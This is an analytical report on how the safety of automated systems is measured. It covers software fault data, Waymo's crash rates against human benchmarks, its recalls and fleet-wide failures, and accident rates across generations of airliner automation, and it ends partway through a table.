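Rare faults can make up most of the faults in a program. In *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984), Edward Adams of IBM used the service records of nine large software products to estimate how long one installation would have to run, on average, before each fault caused a failure. The estimate was about 5,000 years for roughly a third of the faults. Only around 2% of faults would appear within about five years, and they caused a large share of the failures that customers experienced.

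IBM could observe faults that each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of running time because many customers ran the same software at once. A thousand installations accumulate that much running time in five years. But fixing one of these faults achieves little. If a program has 1,000 of them, together they cause one failure every five years on each installation, and removing one reduces that rate by 0.1%. Adams found that most of the benefit of installing corrections in advance came from fixing a small number of frequent faults in the first year or so after release. For the rarest faults, the risk that a correction would introduce a new fault could outweigh the gain.

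Adams's results support both optimists and sceptics about maturing systems. The first corrections bring large gains quickly, but a long list of rare faults remains, and removing them one at a time takes far more exposure than removing the common ones did. Adams studied conventional software, however, and a driverless car that relies on machine learning may have a different mix of faults. Retraining can change its behaviour in many situations at once, for better or worse.

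### Waymo's disengagements

Before driverless cars carried passengers, their developers tested them with a safety driver who could take over. California requires companies to report these takeovers, called disengagements, which happen often enough to be used in growth models. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) used 51 months of Waymo's reports, containing 528 disengagements. After each one, it used several models, including Duane's, to predict how far the cars would drive before the next.

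The models gave different predictions, with the Goel-Okumoto model too optimistic and others too pessimistic. Zhao and colleagues checked each model's earlier predictions against what had happened and adjusted later ones for the bias they found. After this adjustment, most of the models gave similar predictions, with a median of about 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. If disengagements occur at a constant rate over short periods, that median corresponds to one every 10,000 to 11,500 miles on average. Waymo had reported only monthly totals, so the researchers placed the disengagements at random within each month and repeated the process to see whether the random placement affected the results.

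The trend is useful for planning tests, but Zhao and colleagues warn against treating disengagements as a measure of safety. A safety driver may take over when the car would have coped, or fail to take over when it is about to crash. Disengagements can also fall because drivers trust the car more and watch it less closely, which could increase the danger. Companies can lower the figure by testing on easier roads or telling their drivers to intervene less. The disengagement rate also does not show how well any separate safety system stops the car when the main software fails.

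Growth models also cannot prove the very low rates of serious failure that a driverless car needs, partly because a new version can depart from the trend before any failure reveals the change. Crashes per driverless mile are more direct evidence of the cars' safety than disengagements are.

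## Driverless cars against human drivers

Waymo is the only robotaxi company with a published record long enough to compare with human driving. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for IIHS, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than people driving in the same areas. Waymo's own figures, which cover more than five times the distance, show 82% fewer injury crashes. The size of the gap depends on how each side counts crashes, and it has changed little as the cars have gained experience.

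### From 1,692 reports to 64 crashes

Between July 2021 and December 2024, companies sent NHTSA 1,692 reports of crashes involving Level 4 vehicles. Many were duplicates, because companies filed updates and General Motors, which owned Cruise, filed its own copies of Cruise's reports. Removing the duplicates left 977 crashes. Teoh and colleagues excluded 239 that happened off public roads or while a person was driving, or that were not crashes, such as when a parking barrier touched a car. They excluded two more because the reports had too little detail to judge, which left 736.

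For each of these crashes, the researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous company name. They always counted crashes in which an airbag deployed, but usually excluded those in which someone complained of pain and then left the scene. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and kept both groups, 22% of the 736. Waymo's cars were in 89 of the 159 crashes they kept, and 64 of those 89 happened with no human driver in the Waymo car.

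Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles in that period, so its rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. The human rate was 4.06, counting drivers in police-reported crashes and excluding freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not drive at the time. Waymo's rate was 60% to 75% lower, a 95% confidence interval that allows for chance variation in the counts.

The comparison depends heavily on the researchers' judgement about which crashes to count. Waymo's driverless cars were in 372 of the 736 crashes. Counting all 372 would give Waymo a rate of 7.4 crashes per million miles, 83% above the human rate, while counting only the 25 definite cases would put it 88% below. The two rates would be equal if 55% of Waymo's crashes were serious enough to report, but the researchers found that 17% were.

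The researchers also checked their answers against signs of police involvement in the federal data. Such signs appeared in 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of the "no" crashes. If the researchers wrongly rejected 16% of Waymo's minor crashes, adding those back would raise its rate to about 2.3, still 44% below the human rate.

### Results by city and severity

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Difference |
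|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The Austin result, which IIHS rounds to 4% in its press release, comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate there would have been 48% below the human rate. By June 2026, its cars had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and Waymo reported 84% fewer injury crashes there than its human benchmark.

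The human figure for San Francisco covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mainly in the dense city itself, so the comparison probably understates Waymo's advantage there. The comparison for Phoenix may overstate it, because Arizona's police records include more minor human crashes. Arizona's threshold for a police-reported crash is $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas.

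Injury crash counts depend less on damage thresholds. Waymo had 14 injury crashes, or 0.28 per million miles, against 1.49 for human drivers, a reduction of 81%. Seven more Waymo crashes had injuries of unknown severity. Counting all such crashes as injury crashes for both groups lowers the reduction to about 75%. Single-vehicle crashes were 85% less common for Waymo, at 0.08 per million miles against 0.54, though Waymo's figure is based on only four crashes.

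### How Waymo matches its cars with people

Waymo's latest release covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

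To build the human benchmark, Waymo takes police-reported crashes and mileage from the counties where its cars operate, including only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, to match its own record, and divides the human injury rate by 0.68 to allow for unreported crashes.

The last step weights each part of a city by how much Waymo drives there. If people have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and Waymo drives 80% of its miles downtown, the benchmark is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2, or 5.2 crashes per million miles. The method can't adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. This may bias the comparison against Waymo, since crash rates are higher late at night and 41% of its crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes.

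Waymo's percentages imply about 183 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 1,024. Chance variation in that count gives a 95% interval of roughly 79% to 85% fewer crashes. The interval doesn't include error in the human benchmark, which is the larger uncertainty. Without the benchmark's correction for unreported crashes, the reduction would be about 74%. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* suggests that the cars are probably even safer than the figures show, partly because many crashes go unreported, but Waymo's injury benchmark already corrects for this.

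IIHS's 81% and Waymo's 82% agree less closely than they seem to, because they count different crashes. Waymo includes every alleged injury, while the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues includes only crashes serious enough to report. As a result, Waymo's estimate of its cars' injury crash rate is more than twice the IIHS estimate. Its human benchmark is also more than twice as high. The difference is greatest in San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and the IIHS figure for the wider area is 1.27. Correcting for unreported crashes raises the IIHS figure only to about 1.9. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the weighting of Waymo's benchmark towards dense districts. Against a benchmark of 1.9, Waymo's San Francisco rate would be 64% lower instead of 90%. Waymo has fewer injury crashes than human drivers under either benchmark, but the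 size of the reduction depends on which one is used.

### Whether the advantage has grown

Waymo reported 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over its first 7.1 million miles, 81% fewer over 127 million and 82% fewer over 271 million. These figures are cumulative, but subtracting each release from the next gives the results for the added miles. The crash counts below are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and could be off by one or two.

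| Miles added | Million miles | Waymo injury crashes | Expected from people | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To September 2025 | 127.2 | 94 | 505 | 0.74 | 4.0 | −81% |
| October–December 2025 | 43.5 | 28 | 161 | 0.64 | 3.7 | −83% |
| January–March 2026 | 49.9 | 34 | 197 | 0.68 | 3.9 | −83% |
| April–June 2026 | 50.7 | 27 | 161 | 0.53 | 3.2 | −83% |

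The fall to 0.53 in the last quarter may partly reflect where the cars drove. The human benchmark fell too, which suggests that Waymo had moved into areas where people also crash less. If its cars had kept the original 81% reduction against the benchmark, they would have had about 30 injury crashes in that quarter, and they had 27. The January–March row also includes all of Atlanta's earlier miles, because Waymo added the city to its comparison in that release.

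Under the Duane model, Waymo's cumulative injury-crash rate fell with an exponent of about 0.12 between 127 million and 271 million miles, compared with 0.49 for the Reaper drone. Waymo (2026) presents the steady result as an achievement because the service had meanwhile expanded to airports and to Atlanta's different roads. That is a fair point about new places, but human drivers' crash rate on the added miles was no higher than before, so the benchmark provides no evidence that harder driving masked an improvement.

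Serious-injury crashes, which include fatal ones, seem to show more progress. The reduction relative to human drivers was 91% through June 2025, according to EVMagz. Waymo's own figures put it at 90% through September, 92% through December, 94% through March 2026 and 95% in the latest release. The percentages imply that Waymo had a total of three such crashes by September 2025 and still three by June 2026, while the number expected from human drivers rose from 30 to 58.

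Waymo's cars went 144 million miles without another serious crash, while the human benchmark predicts 28 over that distance. This is strong evidence that they have fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but weaker evidence that they improved. If their rate had never changed, there would still have been a 10% chance of all three crashes falling in the first 127 million miles. The 95% interval for three crashes against 58 expected is about 85% to 99% fewer than the benchmark, which overlaps heavily with the September 2025 interval of 71% to 98%. The newest figures may also rise, because Waymo lists a case as "unknown" until it gets a police report confirming whether the injury was serious.

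The evidence of improvement is better for the early years. In the IIHS data, Waymo's crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, with declines in both Phoenix and San Francisco, while the human rate barely changed. But the drop could be due to chance, since 16 of the 63 crashes in those two years happened in 2023 and a constant rate would have put about 12 there. The injury crash rate fell more steeply, from 0.66 to 0.20 per million miles, but there were only six injury crashes in 2023 and eight in 2024.

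Comparisons over longer periods are unreliable because Waymo has changed its methods, as listed in its release notes (Waymo, 2025). In October 2024 the company began weighting the benchmark by location and reviewing case files for injuries it had previously missed. In 2025 it removed police-reported crashes from its main page because California's records leave out many minor crashes by human drivers. It also dropped the comparison for all property damage after NHTSA changed the reporting rules.

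### Insurance claims

Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to count third-party liability claims, which people make against a vehicle's owner or operator for damage or injury. These claims depend partly on who was at fault, whereas the crash figures include every collision. A first study covered 3.8 million miles and found no injury claims and 76% fewer property-damage claims than for human drivers.

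The larger study, by Di Lillo and colleagues in 2024, covered 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that Waymo had nine property-damage claims and two injury claims. Di Lillo and colleagues compared Waymo with all human-driven cars and separately with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have more safety equipment. The expected claims in this table follow from the published percentages.

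| Claims over 25.3 million miles | Waymo | Expected, all human-driven cars | Expected, newer human-driven cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 75 (Waymo 88% lower) | 64 (Waymo 86% lower) |
| Injury | 2 | 25 (Waymo 92% lower) | 20 (Waymo 90% lower) |

Drivers of newer cars had only 14% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than drivers in general, so having newer cars explains little of Waymo's advantage. Because Waymo had only two injury claims, the true reduction in injury claims compared with all cars could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 99%, allowing for chance alone.

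### Which crashes disappear and which remain

Driverless cars avoid some kinds of crash far better than others. These are Waymo's injury crashes through June 2026, by type.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from people | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
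| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Intersections account for almost half of the injury crashes that Waymo avoided. Front-to-rear crashes make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with 17% of those expected from human drivers, and in most of Waymo's, another driver probably hit the Waymo. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead in two crashes and were hit from behind in 13. They hit the vehicle ahead at a rate 91% lower than human drivers did. They were also hit from behind at a 40% lower rate, but chance could explain that difference.

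*Where ADS Crashes Differ* extends the analysis to companies that do not publish their mileage by comparing the share of driverless-car crashes of each type with the share among human-driven vehicles from 2021 to 2024. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share, depending on the definition of a reportable crash and the weighting of the human data. For single-vehicle crashes, it was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share. For every 100 rear-end crashes in which someone hit a driverless car, there were about 12 in which the driverless car hit someone else. In the human data, the two counts are equal by construction. Without Waymo, the figure is about 14 instead of 12, but it is based on so few crashes that the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 45.

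The finding about turning is less secure than the others. A language model classified the crashes from the companies' descriptions, and its accuracy in identifying turns across another vehicle's path can't be checked directly against the federal data. Shares also can't show whether a type of crash has become rarer per mile, since its share can rise because other types have fallen.

The types of crash help explain why Waymo's overall advantage has levelled off. Better software can stop a car from running a red light, but it has less control over whether a driver looking at a phone hits the car from behind. Outside front-to-rear crashes, Waymo had 88% fewer injury crashes than human drivers through September 2025 and 89% fewer through June 2026. Those reductions were already so large that further progress would barely change the total.

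### Slow streets and average drivers

Analysts object that Waymo's cars keep to urban roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). In the IIHS study, none of Waymo's 64 crashes happened on a road with a speed limit above 45 mph, while at least 20% of human drivers' crashes did, even with freeways excluded. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate separate crash rates by speed limit because nobody has the mileage data for both groups. Waymo's weighting by location partly answers the objection by comparing its cars with people driving in the same districts, but it does not distinguish quiet streets from busy ones within a district. The results therefore apply to city driving and provide little evidence about rural highways.

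Another objection is that the benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo replies that the benchmark is meant to measure the effect on roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. But to do better than Waymo, careful drivers would need to have fewer than a fifth as many injury crashes as the average driver. Sobriety alone would not produce so large a gap, although sober drivers who were also skilled and attentive would be harder to beat.

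### Company data and empty cars

Waymo supplies both the crash reports and the mileage, so even IIHS's independent analysis depends on company data. NHTSA can penalise companies for incomplete crash reports, as it did when Cruise failed to fully report a crash with a pedestrian, but reporting mileage is voluntary.

The wording of the reports also affects judgements about who caused a crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* identified 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the language model recognised only seven of them from the companies' descriptions. Judgements about cause are therefore weaker evidence than counts of injuries or airbag deployments. Teoh and colleagues relied on similar descriptions when they judged that Waymo's cars were, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes.

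Robotaxis also drive many miles with nobody inside, so fewer people can get hurt. Of the 64 Waymo cars, 31 were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* finds that someone was injured in 14% of crashes involving empty driverless cars, 44% involving occupied ones and 66% involving human-driven vehicles. Empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in injury share between driverless and human-driven cars.

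Empty trips can make crashes less severe because fewer people are in the car, but they don't reduce the number of crashes. Airbags deploy whether or not a Waymo is occupied, and crashes with an airbag deployment were 82% less common than in the human benchmark. Having fewer people at risk benefits the public but doesn't make the car safer for a passenger. Empty trips could also add traffic, but at Waymo's reported rates, its cars would have to drive about 5.6 miles for every human mile they replaced before the number of injury crashes rose.

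### Too few deaths to compare

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in 50 million miles of driving by Waymo's driverless cars. Human drivers in the same areas would have about one over that distance, so zero is weak evidence. Over 271 million miles, the same rate implies about six. Waymo does not publish deaths separately, but it has three confirmed crashes with serious injury or death, so at most three confirmed crashes were fatal. Even if all three were, cars no safer than human drivers would have a 15% chance of having that few fatal crashes.

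Waymo has also used simulation, replaying fatal human crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results cover crashes that people cause, but not fatal mistakes that only a machine would make.

### Other companies

Waymo's results do not show that driverless cars in general have reached the same level. Cruise had 41 police-reportable crashes in driverless operation, 38 of them in 2023. Cruise stopped driverless operation that year after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Waymo had 16 such crashes in 2023 over 9.1 million miles. Cruise's mileage is unknown, but to match the human crash rate in the San Francisco area that year, it would have had to drive about 14 million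 driverless miles, about one and a half times Waymo's total.

Side-on collisions made up 29% of Cruise's driverless crashes and 17% of Waymo's. The researchers judged Cruise's cars to be definitely or possibly the main contributor in 22% of their crashes, compared with 16% for Waymo's. These differences might reflect the streets each company used as well as its software. Cruise recorded its driverless cars as having a remote operator, while Waymo recorded no operator, so an analyst who selects only crashes with no operator will get almost only Waymo's.

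Zoox had 53 crashes in the IIHS sample, of which the researchers judged 10 police-reportable. None of the 53 was identified as driverless, so these crashes are evidence about testing with a person in the car. The data also lack Zoox's mileage.

Tesla began carrying robotaxi passengers in Austin in June 2025, after the IIHS study period. At first an employee sat in the front passenger seat and could stop the car, so the record of those trips leaves out any crashes the employee prevented. As with Cruise, outsiders can't calculate a matched rate for Tesla without the missing mileage data. Tesla's published safety figures for its customers' cars can't substitute for robotaxi data, because those drivers supervise a Level 2 system.

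NHTSA's order applies only to American roads, so it provides no record of the robotaxis that Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run in Chinese cities. The rides or miles a company announces show how much experience its cars have, but comparing those cars with human drivers would also require complete crash reports and a human benchmark from the same streets, where traffic and police reporting differ from those in Phoenix or San Francisco.

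## When conditions or software change

Waymo's low crash rate was measured on city streets with particular versions of its software, so it is weaker evidence about other roads or later versions. Suppose a software fault makes a car fail once every million miles, but only on freeways. Driving 100 million miles on freeways would almost certainly reveal the fault and give engineers a chance to fix it. Driving the same distance on city streets would not reveal it, so the first freeway passengers would be exposed to the fault.

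Waymo widened its operating domain quickly. In November 2025, it opened freeways to passengers and California extended its permitted area to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. A year later it offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, Scripps News reports. A past record may not apply to new roads, and an update can create the same problem on familiar ones because it replaces part of the software that produced that record.

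### School buses

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users will do. The software already had a feature that moved the car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, this feature sometimes treated a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction and drove it past the extended stop arm, which the feature had not done before the update. Waymo described the fault in its recall notice to the regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

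Engineers found the cause in October. Between November 5 and 17, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars so that staying still for a school bus took priority over clearing its path. The company linked 12 police citations but no collisions to the fault.

Other violations came before the faulty release and after the fix. Atlanta's schools had reported cases since May (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?*, 2025), so there was probably more than one cause. In Austin, the cars committed about 1.5 violations a week up to November 20 (Las Vegas Review-Journal, *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*), and the school district had counted 20 by December 1. The total was 23 by late January (Blad, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, 2026). Three more in about seven weeks is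 a much slower pace, even allowing for the winter holiday.

At least one of the later violations had a different cause. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US accident investigation board, describes a Waymo car that correctly stopped for a bus in Austin on January 12. The car prompted a remote assistant to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

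In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the known violations came after it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* also quotes Waymo as saying it had received no citations since March. The rate of violations may still have fallen after the fix, since the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before it and the inquiry opened a year after it. The months without citations are encouraging, though they include the summer holidays.

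### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected the water and slowed down but kept going. That same day, Waymo began an interim remedy, changing its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from faster roads when flooding was likely. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the recall, which covered 3,791 cars. Waymo had not finished a permanent remedy when it filed the recall in May.

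A month after the interim measure, several cars still encountered floodwater in Atlanta and one needed recovery, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. Waymo paused its service there. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that on November 18 one car broke down in a San Francisco flood and another blocked traffic at a flooded intersection. Waymo had already reduced its fleet because of the forecast. On November 23 it stopped all service in the city before the next storms arrived, according to Barmann's *Monday Morning Headlines* (2026). Waymo had become quicker to take its cars off the road, but that does not mean the cars had become better at handling floods.

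### Closed freeway lanes

The freeway failures began with six incidents in Phoenix in April 2026, when cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' ability to recognise closures. On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed these failures to software that did not recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

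Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and recalled 3,871 cars in June. The update made the cars recognize construction zones better, give those zones higher priority and slow down if they might be in one. Waymo also gave remote assistants more ability to help. The company began returning cars to freeways on June 25, though Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* dates the return to July. In August, Waymo expanded its California service area.

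The same kind of failure then happened again. Waymo recorded eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which summarises the later recall notices. On November 5, three cars entered a construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles conducting a traffic break.

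In a traffic break, police cars weave slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back from a hazard. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan remembers being confused the first time but still slowing down and staying behind the police. The June update had improved how the robotaxis responded to emergency vehicles when they detected a possible construction zone, but a traffic break can happen anywhere on a freeway.

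California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11. Waymo suspended freeway rides nationwide the same day (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). On November 19, the company filed two recalls. The recall for closed lanes (NHTSA number 26E086) had no software remedy yet, so the cars stayed off freeways.

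The other recall, 26E087, involved police officers directing traffic by hand. In May a car stopped for an officer, but passing traffic then blocked its view. The car moved forward and hit another vehicle. Waymo finished updating the cars' response to hand signals on November 6, too recently to tell whether the failure will return.

### What crash rates miss

The closed-lane incidents in October and November involved no collisions or injuries, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. A crash rate therefore doesn't distinguish them from uneventful driving, and Waymo's published comparison with human drivers also excludes freeways.

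Eleven incidents without a collision are also weak evidence that such incidents are safe. If each had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 11. The true risk may be far lower, but 11 incidents are too few to show that, especially when several cars enter the same closure and face much the same danger. The risk also depends on whether workers are present, so a car that drives through a construction zone at night may meet nobody but could kill a worker if it did the same during a shift.

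A CNN analysis in June 2026 found hundreds of reported incidents in which robotaxis ran red lights, drove into oncoming traffic or came within inches of pedestrians. Waymo said the incidents were largely isolated. The company provides about 500,000 rides a week, so a few hundred incidents are a tiny share of its trips. People also run red lights, but without a matching count for human drivers, it is impossible to tell from these incidents which group does so more often. The incidents do show that robotaxis can have a low injury rate and still drive dangerously, since dangerous driving doesn't always hurt someone.

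### A thousand separate errors or one shared error

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault or event makes many units fail together. Suppose each of 1,000 human drivers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a certain error on any day, independently of the others. Suppose also that 1,000 identical self-driving cars share a fault that some event triggers on one day in 1,000, and that every car fails on that day.

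| | 1,000 independent drivers | 1,000 cars with one shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days with no failures | 37% | 99.9% |
| Typical worst day in 1,000 | 5 or 6 failures | 1,000 failures |

The failure rates are equal, but a city could cope with five or six stranded vehicles far more easily than 1,000. The cars would also look more reliable most of the time, since someone who watched them for a year would have a 69% chance of seeing no failures.

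Real fleets lie between the two columns. If only a tenth of the cars' failures came from the shared fault and the rest were independent, the fleet would still average one failure a day, but all 1,000 cars would fail together about once in 27 years.

Waymo had a small common-cause failure in Phoenix in December 2023. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, and a Waymo car wrongly predicted the pickup's path and hit it. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car running the same software made the same error and hit the same pickup, as CNN's *Waymo recalls software after two self-driving cars hit the same truck* (2024) reports. Two human drivers could also have both misjudged the pickup's path, but not because of shared software.

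### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog and left some cars waiting. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller outages.

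Waymo later reported to the state that there were 1,593 stoppages and about 70 remote operators on duty at any time, according to World Journal's *停電應變失靈 Waymo認車隊停擺1600次*. That is about 23 stoppages per operator, in addition to any requests from other cities. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, drawing on a Fast Company investigation, reports that each stoppage lasted at least two minutes, workers had to move about 60 cars by hand, and one car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

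Remote assistance can handle many cars because they rarely need help at the same time. During the power cut, many needed it at once. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that the cellular network also failed, so some cars lost contact with the people who could have helped them. Cars also blocked each other. A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society points out that freeing one robotaxi could require moving another first, which is difficult for a system that treats each car separately.

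The failed traffic lights also delayed human drivers, and Waymo blames the number of failed lights for most of the gridlock. But human drivers can decide when to cross a dark junction without waiting for a remote operator. Waymo has since given its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross more decisively. Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told Reuters that after such a response to a blackout, regulators should demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake (*Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, Cyprus Mail, 2026).

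Better handling of dark signals could not have prevented the city's next mass stranding. After the fireworks on July 4, 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*.

### Fast corrections and smaller domains

When a fleet shares a software fault, one update can also correct it in every car. Waymo's school-bus update reached every affected car within 18 days of the decision to release it.

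An operator can also reduce the danger before anyone understands the fault by restricting where its cars drive, which nobody can do for all human drivers after a crash. Waymo restricted driving near likely floods on the day of the April incident, and it restricted freeway driving the day after the seven cars entered the Bay Area closure.

This protection depends on the operator's willingness to stop. According to Shepardson (2026), the Austin school district asked Waymo to suspend operations around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it had solved the school-bus problem, and Waymo refused. The company's safety chief said its cars safely handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide when to suspend operations, given documented proof that its software is breaking traffic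 law.

Restricting the conditions in which automated cars operate can also improve their safety record without improving the cars. For example, a fleet's crash rate may fall if its operator keeps the cars off the road during storms.

### Rarer failures or different ones

Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, as the Los Angeles Times found, but the faults behind its recalls have changed. KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes* lists three recalls from 2024 and 2025, all after collisions with objects such as a towed pickup, a utility pole, gates and chains. Of the five later recalls, over school buses, floods, construction zones, closed lanes and hand signals, only the one over hand signals followed a reported collision. Most of the newer faults concern when a car should stop or stay out of an area, rather than whether it can avoid hitting something.

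The evidence of improvement at closed lanes is weak. Waymo reported 13 failures of this kind over 38 days in April and May, and 11 over 40 days in October and November, after the June update. The two counts may use different definitions, and the company restricted freeway driving for part of the spring period. It had also expanded its service by the autumn, so the rate per freeway mile may have fallen. But for the update to have prevented three quarters of these failures, freeway mileage would have had to more than triple between the two periods.

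## Automation and accident rates in airliners

Airliners have a much longer record of automation than driverless cars. Pilots have stayed in the cockpit throughout, so the record is mostly a comparison of crews with more automation and crews with less. The few cases in which the machine acts alone come from fighters and small planes.

### What cockpit automation does

An autopilot holds the height, heading or rate of climb that the pilots select, and an autothrottle adjusts engine power to hold a speed. A flight management system stores the whole route and calculates the path and speeds that the autopilot and autothrottle follow.

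A terrain awareness and warning system compares the aircraft's path with a digital map of the ground and sounds an alarm if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. In an airliner, the pilots still have to pull up. The system is designed to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground or water, usually without realising how close it is.

Envelope protection limits what pilots can do. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. If the pilot of an Airbus A320 pulls the stick all the way back, the computers stop raising the nose before the wings stall. Boeing's 777 and 787 have softer limits, which a pilot can exceed by applying enough force to the controls. The protection depends on good sensor data. Air France 447, an Airbus A330, lost the protection in 2009 when ice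 blocked its airspeed sensors.

Automatic landing, which airline pilots use mainly in fog, needs backups because there is little time to recover from a failure near the ground. Designers therefore give the system two or three channels, each able to guide the landing. With two channels, the system cannot tell which one is faulty if they disagree, so it disconnects and the pilots take over. With three, it follows the two that agree and continues the landing. If each of the three channels had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a landing, and the failures were independent, the chance of two or more failing would be about 1 in 33 million. A fault shared by all three channels would remove most of that benefit.

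### Four generations of jets

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025*, published in February 2026, sorts Western-built jets into four generations by cockpit technology. Its accident rates are averages over ten years.

| Generation | Main additions | Examples | Fatal accidents per million flights | Ten years ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Early autopilots | Comet, Boeing 707 | 2.45 | About 1981 |
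| Second | Better autopilot and autothrottle | Boeing 727, early 737s and 747s | 1.11 | About 2008 |
| Third | Electronic displays, flight management, terrain warning | Later 737s, 757, 767 | 0.14 | 2025 |
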